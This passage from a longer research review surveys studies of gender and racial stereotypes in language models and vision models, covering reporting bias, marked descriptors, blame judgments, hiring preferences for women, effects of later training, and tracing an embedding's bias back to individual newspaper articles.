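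Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the large models could have succeeded without working out the facts from indirect evidence. They may have memorised longer passages that do state an object's usual colour, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss. They may also have learned how people use "most", since the prompt asked what colour "most" bananas have, and few people write that most bananas are green. The form of the question also matters, as the largest PaLM model got only 53% right without the five examples.

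*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five models assigned to the sentences in each of many pairs. The models nearly always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher", but they were less consistent in ranking "The nanny tutored the boy" above "The boy tutored the nanny". The paper suggests reporting bias as one explanation, because people write a lot about unlikely events and almost never about impossible ones. A man working as a nurse is at most unlikely, so it belongs with the cases on which the models were less consistent.

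People who must rely on descriptions can have the same problem. Kauf and colleagues cite research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours reflected the inadequate information in sighted people's descriptions.

### What caption writers leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from pictures with captions. They predicted from Grice's maxims that people would rarely mention where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happens before or after. Someone captioning a photograph of a cat and a dog writes "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog" or "there are no parrots".

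They searched LAION, a collection of about 2 billion web captions, for words such as "under", "three", "not" and "before", and checked samples by hand to estimate how many captions used them to describe the picture. They then tested OpenCLIP models, which learned from LAION to match pictures with captions. The last two rows of the table come from a separate experiment, in which people captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions.

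| | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score of one large OpenCLIP model | 26% | 60% | 13% | 59% |
| Score from guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| New captions, ordinary instructions | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| New captions, instructions asking for all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The model did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". For example, it tended to choose a caption that said a brown dog was "not brown". Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, larger models and more captions did not improve scores for spatial relations or time, and barely helped with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered three of the four scores.

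Some commercial models did far better. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on spatial relations and 97% on time, though only 65% on negation. The developers of these models have not published the training data, so we can't tell whether size or better data made the difference. But Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, also scored 98% on spatial relations, which suggests that size is not essential. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) describes a test in which 20 popular models also did significantly worse on questions containing negation.

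The experiment with new instructions shows that caption writers can supply the missing information when asked. Asking for longer captions alone was not enough. When Kamath and colleagues required at least 50 words, people mentioned positions and numbers about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions used negation or referred to time.

There is less evidence that such captions would fix the models. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect enough of them to train on, so they mixed an existing set of counting questions with other data to match the 39% in the table. Training on this mixture raised one model's counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

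### Why colours were easier

The two sets of results are compatible because a model can infer a colour from other text. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so every caption that mentions something black helps a model learn the word, and "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. A model trained only on text can similarly infer the colour of bananas from a recipe that calls for yellow bananas and a description of a banana-coloured dress. "Before" is different because a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam, so examples of one teach a model little about the other.

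Omission only partly explains the failures on captions. Even 0.1% of 2 billion captions is about 2 million, so the models had examples to learn from. But OpenCLIP learns by picking the right caption for a picture from a group of captions. If only one caption in the group mentions a cat and a dog, the model can pick it without using the words "left of". Kamath and colleagues point out that this kind of training lets a model ignore such details even when writers include them.

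A large language model can probably infer the gender mix of a job, much as it can infer an object's colour, by combining clues such as pronouns and names. Men's kindness may be harder to infer. If writers seldom mention whether men are kind, other sentences supply few clues, and more text of the same sort would repeat the omission. Some indirect clues exist, since a story can show a man being kind without using the word. No test on colours or captions has checked whether job gender mix and kindness differ in this way.

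### Race and sexuality in descriptions of women

Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez studied people rather than objects. They first counted how often a racial descriptor came before "woman", "man" or "person" in a 20-billion-word corpus of online news. The table gives the counts per 10,000 uses of each word.

| Descriptor | "woman" | "man" | "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Black | 160 | 130 | 38 |
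| Hispanic | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Native American | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Native Hawaiian | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 48 | 53 | 19 |

Every descriptor except "white" is more common before "woman" than before "man", and "Asian" is nearly three times as common. "Black" is also far more common than "white", although many more Americans are white. Like counts of "male nurse", these counts don't show how many people of each group the journalists wrote about, and the news may have featured more Asian women than Asian men.

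To test language models, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez built a dataset called MARB from 28,500 sentences found on the web. A third contain "a person", a third "a woman" and a third "a man". For each sentence they made marked versions by adding a descriptor of race, sexuality, gender identity or disability, so that "I was talking to a woman" became "I was talking to a trans woman". They then compared each marked sentence with the original by its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of a text:

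$$\mathrm{PPL}(W)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

*N* is the number of words, and *P* is the probability that the model assigns to each word based on the words before it. If the four words of a sentence have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, the perplexity is 4.5, as if the model were choosing between 4.5 equally likely words each time. If these probabilities stay the same, adding a fifth word with a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity to 8.3, while adding one with a probability of 0.3 lowers it to 4.2. For models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides, the researchers hid each word in turn and combined the probabilities in the same way.

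They summarised the results with a number that is 1 if a descriptor raised the perplexity of every sentence, 0 if increases and decreases balanced, and −1 if it lowered the perplexity of every sentence. A lower number means the model predicted the descriptor more easily. The table shows the results for race, first for women and then for men.

| Descriptor | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
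| Asian | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
| black | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.55 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
| Hispanic | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| white | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.72 |

The models predicted descriptors more easily for women in every case except "white" in BERT, where the gap was slightly reversed. In all three models the gap was largest for "Asian", which also had the largest gap among the more common descriptors in the news. The sentences about women differed from those about men, so differences in subject matter could explain a general gap such as ALBERT's. They are less likely to explain the extra gap for "Asian", because the researchers put every descriptor into the same sentences.

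The results for "white" fit the theory of marking less well. If white is the default that writers leave unsaid, "white" should be among the hardest descriptors to predict, but it was among the easiest. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest this is because online discussion of race centres on the United States and often treats race as a division between black and white people. The words "black" and "white" are also common in other contexts, which may make them easier to predict.

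The tests for sexuality and gender identity used Mistral, Llama and Gemma, three models that generate text. Mistral's figures were much lower for women than for men with "bisexual" (0.32 against 0.62) and "transgender" (0.62 against 0.92). Most of the figures for Llama and Gemma were so close to 1 for both genders that they left little room for a difference, so the evidence comes mainly from Mistral. The dataset also covers disability, but the two published experiments do not.

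The male-default account, on which being a woman is itself a marked attribute, could explain the general pattern, but not why the gaps are largest for particular groups. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez point out that people often sexualise Asian women and trans women, which would explain those larger gaps. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) found a related pattern in fiction, where predicted substitutes for "woman" sometimes included words such as "Muslims", "immigrants" and "lesbian", which were largely absent for "man". The pattern was rare, with words for religion, race and immigration appearing at only 27 positions in one collection and 19 in the other.

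MARB tests whether gender affects the mention of other attributes. It doesn't test whether a model mentions gender itself, although the same method could compare "a carpenter" with "a female carpenter". The nearest evidence is about images. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2022 that CLIP tended to label white and male faces just "person", and to give other faces labels that specified race or gender.

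### When the sentence contradicts the stereotype

A model that has learned what is typical must also be able to recognise exceptions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows models a picture of a blue strawberry and asks either what colour it is or what colour strawberries usually are. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) ran a similar test for gender in *Is She Even Relevant?*, using sentences such as "The woman is a plumber".

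Researchers trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch on 508 books (about 26 million words) from the SoNaR-500 corpus. They found a gender direction in its embeddings by separating words such as "father" from words such as "mother". Then they put job titles into 5,148 short sentences and checked whether each title's embedding fell on the side matching the gender of the person in the sentence. It did in 82.55% of sentences that matched the stereotype and 43.71% of those that contradicted it, compared with 50% for guessing.

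The person in the sentence mattered little, which these averages do not show. Some Dutch job titles have a female form, such as *verpleegster* for a female nurse, while the plain form *verpleger* can refer to anyone. The table restates the accuracy figures as the share of titles classed as female.

| Job title | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Men's jobs, plain form | 7% | 9% |
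| Women's jobs, plain form | 60% | 60% |
| Men's jobs, female form | – | 83% |
| Women's jobs, female form | – | 97% |

Changing the person from a man to a woman made almost no difference to the plain titles, but adding the female ending had a large effect. This model therefore barely distinguished the exceptions from the rule, even though it computed a new embedding for the title in every sentence.

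The Dutch language may explain part of this result. Many plain job titles were historically male, and because writers can use a female form for a woman, the plain form may appear mostly in text about men. English has no such alternative for "plumber". The corpus was also tiny compared with those used to train current models, and a larger one might have contained enough mentions of women plumbers for the model to learn from.

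The test also covered only the embedding of the job title. The information that the plumber is a woman may remain in the embedding of "woman", where the model could still use it to predict "she" in the next sentence. Klein and colleagues did not test this, and they limit their conclusions to the model's internal representations.

### From predictions to conduct

MARB measures how well models predict a descriptor that researchers have added to an existing sentence. Nearly all the published figures are well above zero, even for Asian women, so the models predicted most sentences better without the descriptor. A model could therefore be more likely to mention race for women than for men and still rarely mention it in its own writing.

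The models are also old. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 and RoBERTa from 2019, and the versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma in MARB from 2023 and 2024. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez tested their six models without further training, whereas developers train today's assistants on instructions and judgments of their replies, which can change how often the assistants mention a person's race or gender. The colour tests suggest that a failure in a small model may not persist in a large one, but the caption tests suggest that size alone may not remove it.

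Studies suggest that models can produce stereotypes when a prompt identifies a person's group. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), models gave feedback on student essays. When the prompt described the student as female, the feedback was more personal and more often encouraged her to connect her argument to empathy and relationships. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models wrote self-descriptions as members of different groups. Those written as non-white people often included words such as "heritage" and "culture". These words were less common when the prompt suggested the group through a name or used an interview format.

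## Language models and favourable stereotypes: questionnaires, judgments and generated text

Researchers have looked for benevolent sexism in language models by giving them questionnaires, asking them to judge conflicts and job applicants, and analysing the letters and stories they write. The results are often inconsistent, even for the same model.

### Questionnaires

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, Glick and Fiske's questionnaire for people. The models rated one statement at a time on the inventory's six-point scale. To check reliability, the researchers reworded the statements, listed the answers in reverse order, or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon.

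They then compared the sexism scores with reference letters that the models wrote for 48 invented people. Half were women called Kelly and half were men called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words from five lists. They expected words for agency, ability and outstanding quality to be more common in men's letters, and words for warmth and hard work to be more common in women's. For each list they calculated an odds ratio:

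$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{n_1/(N_1-n_1)}{n_2/(N_2-n_2)}$$

Here *n* is the number of words from the list and *N* is the total number of words. The subscript 1 stands for the gender the list is supposed to fit, and 2 for the other. The letter score is the average of the five ratios, and a score above 1 means the letters follow the stereotype. The table shows the share of questionnaire answers that stayed the same after each change for seven of the models.

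| Model | Reworded statements | Reversed answers | Changed punctuation | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 74% | 54% | 93% | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 27% | 87% | 1.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 19% | 98% | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68% | 91% | 96% | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 76% | 100% | 1.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 84% | 80% | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 86% | 86% | 1.51 |

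Rewording affected most models about as much as it affected a sample of 144 Americans. Reversing the answers had a larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers, about what random choice among six options would produce.

Across models, the questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism (0.47), and benevolent sexism with respect for authority (0.43), while hostile sexism correlated negatively with concern for fairness (−0.37). But models that rejected more of the sexist statements tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters.

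Jung and colleagues suggest that statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not. The statement is openly about women, so training a model to avoid sexism can lead it to disagree. A request for a letter about Kelly contains nothing objectionable, and neither does a reply that calls her warm. The stereotype appears only when someone compares Kelly's letters with Joseph's, which a person rating one reply at a time would not do.

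Models also tend to give socially acceptable answers to questionnaires on other subjects. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers of 18 models with those of human respondents to large social surveys and found that the models' answers were moderately shifted towards kind and socially desirable ones. The shift was stronger in larger models, and instruction training increased it in Qwen 2.5. This tendency could also explain why sexism and racism scores correlate, since a model that avoids unacceptable answers would score low on both.

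The negative correlation is weak evidence because the published list of warm words used to score the letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Jung and colleagues quote this sentence from a letter by Gemini 2.5 Flash: "Her warm and generous spirit makes her a beloved member of our community." It scores three matches, "warm" once and "her" twice. The same sentence about Joseph would score only two, "warm" and "him".

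This can make otherwise identical letters look stereotyped. Suppose two 300-word letters differ only in names and pronouns, and each has five other words from the warmth list. If Kelly's letter has "her" 12 times and Joseph's has "his" 10 times and "him" twice, the odds ratio for warmth is 2.5. With the other four ratios at 1, the letter score is 1.3. The real scores ranged from 1.42 to 1.75, so the flaw could account for part of the apparent stereotyping. The differences between models are also small, and with the 16 models compared here, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study gives good reason not to treat a low questionnaire score as evidence of unbiased writing, but it doesn't establish that models with less sexist answers write more sexist letters.

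### Blame in everyday conflicts

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested judgments instead of opinions. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the narrator was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, changing only the gender words, to cover every combination of male and female narrator and other party. Four models then judged the narrator.

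| Model | Narrator blamed | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favoured women | Odds of blame with a female narrator | Odds of blame with a female other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8% | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 4% | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 25% | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

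When the narrator was a woman, the odds that the models blamed her were 9–52% lower. Making the other party a woman had a much larger effect, although the models were not judging that person.

In one conflict, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. When both partners were men, all four models judged the narrator not at fault, and Llama's response described the decision as reasonable. When the partner was a woman, all the models except DeepSeek judged him at fault, and Llama's response said he had put his own financial concerns above "your girlfriend's educational goals and aspirations".

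The large odds ratios correspond to modest changes in the probability of most verdicts. If GPT-5 mini had a 2% chance of blaming a narrator, multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise it to about 16%, while a 0.1% chance would rise to only about 0.9%. Many of the changed verdicts may also be random, since repeated runs on the same text produced GPT-5 mini's most common verdict only 90–93% of the time. But random changes should favour men and women equally, so they can't explain why most of the changes favoured women.

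The university example has another problem, because changing one partner's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 conflicts that were clearly not romantic. A female other party still raised the odds of blame by a factor of 2.1 to 4.2. The effect of a female narrator remained significant in three of the four models.

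The rewriting may partly explain the contrast between the two roles. A narrator is usually "I", so the text may reveal the narrator's gender only once or twice, while "she" or "he" can show the other party's gender in every sentence. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, the other party's intended gender was clear in all of them, but the narrator's was clear in only 92%.

To see whether the models were being protective, Sharma and colleagues had them rate the other party in 15% of the conflicts on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was changed to a woman, her rated need for protection rose by 0.31 to 0.52 points and her rated control over the situation fell by 0.15 to 0.22, which fits benevolent sexism. But the models also rated her as more reasonable, and higher ratings for reasonableness, sympathy and harm predicted the changed verdicts more consistently than the need for protection did.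 Some of the favour therefore looks more like the women-are-wonderful effect than protectiveness. The ratings came from separate prompts from the verdicts, so they don't show what caused a verdict.

Favour towards a female other party also varied with the subject of the conflict. It was stronger in conflicts about communication and relationships in all four models, and weaker in family conflicts. In GPT-5 mini and Qwen it was also stronger in conflicts about housework and marriage. A model that has learned that women usually do more housework might judge a refusal to help a woman more harshly, without treating women as delicate.

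The models were generally lenient, so switching to blame the narrator sometimes brought them closer to human opinion. When Llama made this switch because the other party was a woman, the forum's readers had also blamed the narrator in 44% of cases, compared with 17% of the conflicts in which its verdict stayed the same.

The study does not trace the effect to training text. Sharma and colleagues tested only one version of each model, so the results can't show how much of the effect each model learned by predicting text and how much it learned in later training.

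### Letters, biographies and stories

Research on machine-written reference letters began with a 2023 study of ChatGPT and Alpaca by Wan and colleagues. According to *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), the models more often described women in communal terms, such as "kind" and "great to work with", and men in agentic terms, such as "expert" and "a standout in the industry". All of these phrases are compliments, but the ones for men are more about ability. Some studies of human-written letters have found the same contrast, though others have found little difference.

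Such wording can affect how another model treats an application. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models suggested salaries for matched résumés. Changing only names and pronouns made no clear difference: suggested salaries were $63 higher for men, with a margin of error of several hundred dollars. Descriptions with male associations led to suggested salaries $589 higher than descriptions with female associations, even when the name stayed the same. A model that treats the names Kelly and Joseph equally could therefore still suggest a lower salary for Kelly if her letter describes her in more typically female terms.

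Users who ask for text about a worker usually don't specify a gender. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations, and identified each person's gender from pronouns and titles. Women appeared more often than men overall, and in most occupations they made up a larger share of the people described than of US workers. The two newer models wrote about women even more often than GPT-3.5 did.

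The models still described women and men differently. For each occupation, Mickel and colleagues found the words that distinguished the texts about women from those about men. They then checked whether these matched the words the models used when a prompt explicitly asked for a woman or a man. For a set of words *S*, their score is

$$\Delta(S)=D(S,F)-D(S,M),\qquad D(S,T)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\min_{t\in T}d(s,t)$$

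*F* and *M* are the distinctive words from prompts that asked for women and men, and *d* is the distance between two words in a word2vec embedding. *D* is the average distance from each word in *S* to the closest word in the other set. A negative score means that the words in *S* are closer to the words for women than to those for men.

The scores were negative for women and positive for men in every occupation and model with enough data. So when GPT-4o-mini wrote about an engineer and made the engineer a woman, it also used the sort of details it would have used for a "woman engineer". The pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. One weakness of the score is that word2vec's own gender associations could make two sets of words for women look similar even if the models used them differently.

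The words only partly fit benevolent sexism. Thirty groups of similar words were much more common for one gender across several occupations in every model. Most of these were more common for women, including groups around "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire", "awards", "diversity" and "advocate", while a group around "sports" was more common for men. Empathy fits the stereotype of warm women, but describing a woman as a prize-winning engineer who inspires others does not portray her as helpless or confined to the home. Mickel and colleagues argue, however, that such praise makes success look like a matter of individual effort and hides the barriers women face.

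Reporting bias may explain these descriptions better than benevolent sexism does. One group of words contained "woman" and "female", and no equivalent group for men passed the same test. The models therefore marked women's gender even though the prompts hadn't mentioned it. Writers who find a female engineer surprising may be more likely to call her inspiring or mention her work on diversity, and a model could learn these descriptions together with the gender words. Mickel and colleagues did not trace the descriptions to any particular text, so this remains a hypothesis.

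Evidence on appearance is thinner and mostly concerns older models. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), which studies machine-written animal stories, cites research by Lucy and Bamman in which GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports a small test in which ChatGPT wrote 40 stories for each gender and often described female characters as "compassionate". The test used four prompts, each repeated ten times, which is too few to show how common the word is in stories generally.

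Different kinds of writing show different stereotypes. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote career essays. With a prompt designed to produce bias, 93.5% of the essays about women recommended a stereotypically female job. With a neutral prompt, the essays gave both sexes much the same assertive, typically masculine style. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), models summarised people's accounts of their lives and emphasised work for Black women but leisure for white women, a difference that comparing only women with men would have missed.

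Models that judge photographs can connect looks with ability. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed seven models photographs of 462 people, with and without a beauty filter, and asked questions such as whether the person was confident or insecure. The filter usually made the models more likely to choose the favourable trait, including intelligence, so in these tests looking more attractive did not generally make people seem less competent. But in five of the seven models, differences between men and women were larger in the filtered photographs. The models also assigned stereotypically male jobs to men's faces more often than to women's.

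### Hiring tests that favour women

Language models have favoured women in most recent hiring tests, usually by a small margin. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models describe women as warm and men as able.

The largest test, in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), covers 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two invented candidates. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status, and the researchers varied education, experience and skills separately. All 20 models that had gone through later training favoured women. On average they chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, so in a choice between otherwise identical candidates the woman would win about 53 times in 100. An extra year of education had a similar effect.

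*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 13 models decide whether to accept each résumé. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Ten models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, with the largest gap in Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant difference. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 14.5% more likely overall to hire women than otherwise identical men.

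The preference for women also appears outside English-speaking countries. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models rated candidates with Japanese names and gave women scores 0.16 points higher than men with the same qualifications. GPT-4o favoured women most, while the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was not significant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched six models for biases across three decision tasks and found 22 gender biases, all in favour of women.

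A model that favours women in hiring doesn't necessarily favour them in other respects. Mickel and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3.5 favoured women in hiring and another in which it assigned men higher salaries. The preference can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women an average of 7.53 out of 10 when the advertisement used communal language and 6.72 when it used assertive language. Men's scores did not change significantly. This is closer to what the theory of benevolent sexism predicts, that women meet with more approval in roles that fit the stereotype than in other roles.

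### Text, later training or the test

A language model's favour towards women could come from favourable associations in its original training text, later training meant to reduce bias, or features of the test. Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after training on instructions and preferred answers can help show whether the later training contributes.

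Wang and colleagues made this comparison for ten pairs of models. The advantage for women rose from roughly 3% to 13% after later training. This is the best evidence that later training enlarges the preference, because the two models in each pair share an architecture and answered the same questions.

Much of the fivefold increase in the weight given to being a woman may have come from models learning to use the information in a résumé, which would enlarge any slight preference they already had. The base models chose almost at random, and later training also multiplied the weight they gave to qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the weight given to being a woman therefore rose by only about 10–50%.

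Other results point more directly to training against discrimination as the cause. The later-trained models favoured Black candidates as well as women, and the preference for women was larger in better-paid jobs. A stereotype of women as warm and in need of protection would not predict either result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, one of the prompts meant to reduce bias made LLaMA 13B up to three times as likely to hire women as men. If an instruction to be fair can make a model overcorrect, training for fairness might too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* offers the same hypothesis for its results.

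For generated text, the most detailed evidence comes from OLMo 3, a model whose developers have published its training data and its versions at each stage. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four versions write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not specify gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after training on sample instructions and answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after training on problems with checkable solutions. If the base model had written about women in half its stories, the last figure would mean women appeared in about 76% of the final version's stories.

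Their two simple counts of the instruction data don't explain this shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Wang and colleagues studied the safety portion of the same data and found examples that discuss how people treat women or that argue for equality. A few such examples might affect the model more than thousands of ordinary pronouns, but neither group tested this by removing the examples and retraining the model.

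Some of the first increase, from the base model to the next version, could also come from a change of prompt. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person description to continue, but asked the later versions for a story. The later versions all received the same request, but the margins of error for their three odds ratios overlap, so the evidence for a steady rise is weaker than it looks from the ratios alone.

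Later training didn't remove the ordering of occupations by gender. In the statistical model covering all four versions, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a similar pattern in another task, where instruction training generally raised models' expertise scores but left the order of demographic groups much the same. Later training may therefore add women to every occupation while keeping stereotypes that the base model already learned.

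The best evidence that the original training text contains favourable associations with women is that some base models already treat women slightly better than men. When prompts specified gender, the OLMo 3 base model's text about women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on regard, a measure of how favourably a text presents someone socially. The gap was not significant in stories where the base model chose the gender itself. Later training lowered regard for both sexes, but less for women. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), several base models slightly favoured women in hiring, and later training added only a small further advantage. A base model's corpus can contain text written by earlier AI assistants, so these preferences may not come from human writers.

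The original training text is a more plausible source for the warm descriptions in letters than for the preference in hiring. Wan and colleagues found a contrast between kind women and expert men that resembles what Chang and McKeown found in reviews of professors, and training to avoid discrimination would be unlikely to create it. But the resemblance doesn't establish the cause, since people who rate a model's replies could hold the same stereotypes as people who write reviews.

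The design of the test affects the size of the preference, and sometimes its direction. GPT-3.5 favoured men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* but women in the hiring study that Mickel and colleagues cite. GPT-4o favoured women in the Japanese test, but *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that it preferred articles by men when choosing references for academic papers. A model in that task selects authors instead of job applicants, so it may be less likely to treat the choice as a question of fair employment. The résumés that Wang and colleagues used stated gender, race and disability together in one section, which could make a model more likely to treat the choice that way. The preference in hiring appears with several test formats and in two countries, so test design is unlikely to explain all of it.

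Researchers could compare the explanations for the difference in blame by giving Sharma and colleagues' rewritten conflicts, with the same prompt, to the public versions of OLMo 3 from each stage of training. If the base model already blamed narrators more when the other party was a woman, the effect would more likely come from the original corpus. If the effect appeared only after later training, it would more likely come from the instruction data or the choice of preferred answers.

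## Changing and tracing the training text: evidence about causes

A base model's parameters start out random, so its gender stereotypes must depend in some way on the text it trains on. But that text contains pronouns, names, marked phrases, compliments and insults, and the model learns from all of them at once. To find out which of these matter, researchers have to change the text or trace the model's associations back to particular documents.

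Comparing a corpus with a model can't show which text caused the model's behavior. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, counted gender words in sentences that mention 220 occupations in Dolma, the public training corpus of the model OLMo 7B. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the model continue prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] …". The gender mix of the continuations correlated with the mix in the corpus, and the continuations mentioned women even less often than the corpus did. The counted sentences may have caused this, but the model could also have learned from pronouns several sentences later or from the general scarcity of women in the text, and any of these would produce the same correlation.

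*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, under which a feature of the text is a cause if changing only that feature changes what the model does. It needn't be the only cause, and changing it needn't remove the behaviour completely.

### Tracing a bias score to newspaper articles

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each document in a corpus contributes to an embedding's WEAT score. In their main test, a positive score means that science words lie closer to men's words, and arts words closer to women's. They defined a document's contribution as the score with the document in the corpus minus the score without it. They estimated this difference because measuring it directly would require retraining the embedding once per document, and their larger corpus has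 1.4 million *New York Times* articles.

Their embedding was GloVe, which counts how often each pair of words occurs close together and then adjusts the words' numbers to fit the logarithms of those counts. To estimate the effect of removing an article, they subtract its counts from the totals. Then, for each WEAT word in the article, they calculate where its embedding would move:

$$\tilde{w}_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde{X}_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\right]$$

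Here *w* is the word's embedding, *X* its counts with the article, *X̃* its counts without it, and *V* the size of the vocabulary. *L* measures how badly the embedding fits the counts, so the bracket shows the direction and strength of the new counts' push on the embedding. *H* reflects how strongly the word's remaining counts keep its embedding where it is. The last step is to recalculate the WEAT score from the moved embeddings. The method treats GloVe's other parameters as fixed, which makes it fast enough to run on every article.

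Brunet and colleagues checked their estimates by removing sets of articles and training five new embeddings without each set. They used sets because a single article has too small an effect to measure by retraining. The *Times* embeddings had an average score of 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between training runs, and even one of the most influential articles accounted for only 0.006, or about half a percent of the score. The estimated and actual scores agreed closely (*r*² of at least 0.985 in every test). Of 40 sets that the method picked out as influential, 38 changed the score significantly when removed, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

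Removing the 1,000 articles that raised the bias score most, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the bias. Removing the top 10,000 also cut the score of a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the method chose those articles for their effect on GloVe. These results are direct evidence that particular texts cause an association in an embedding.

Many of the articles that raised the score were obituaries of male scientists or reports on their work. One that lowered it was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition. This example helps answer whether writing about exceptions weakens or reinforces a stereotype. The article might leave a reader more convinced that astronomers are men, but it puts "her" near "astronomy", which weakens the stereotype in an embedding. The article that lowered the score most was "Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for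 Some", which seems to be about women as patients. An embedding can therefore become less biased on this test without more text about women scientists.

Simple counts were poor predictors of which documents most affected the score. In a smaller corpus of Simple English Wikipedia articles, removing the ten documents that a PMI-based method ranked highest lowered the score by 4%, while removing the ten that Brunet and colleagues identified lowered it by 40%. Some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, so much of their effect must have been second-order.

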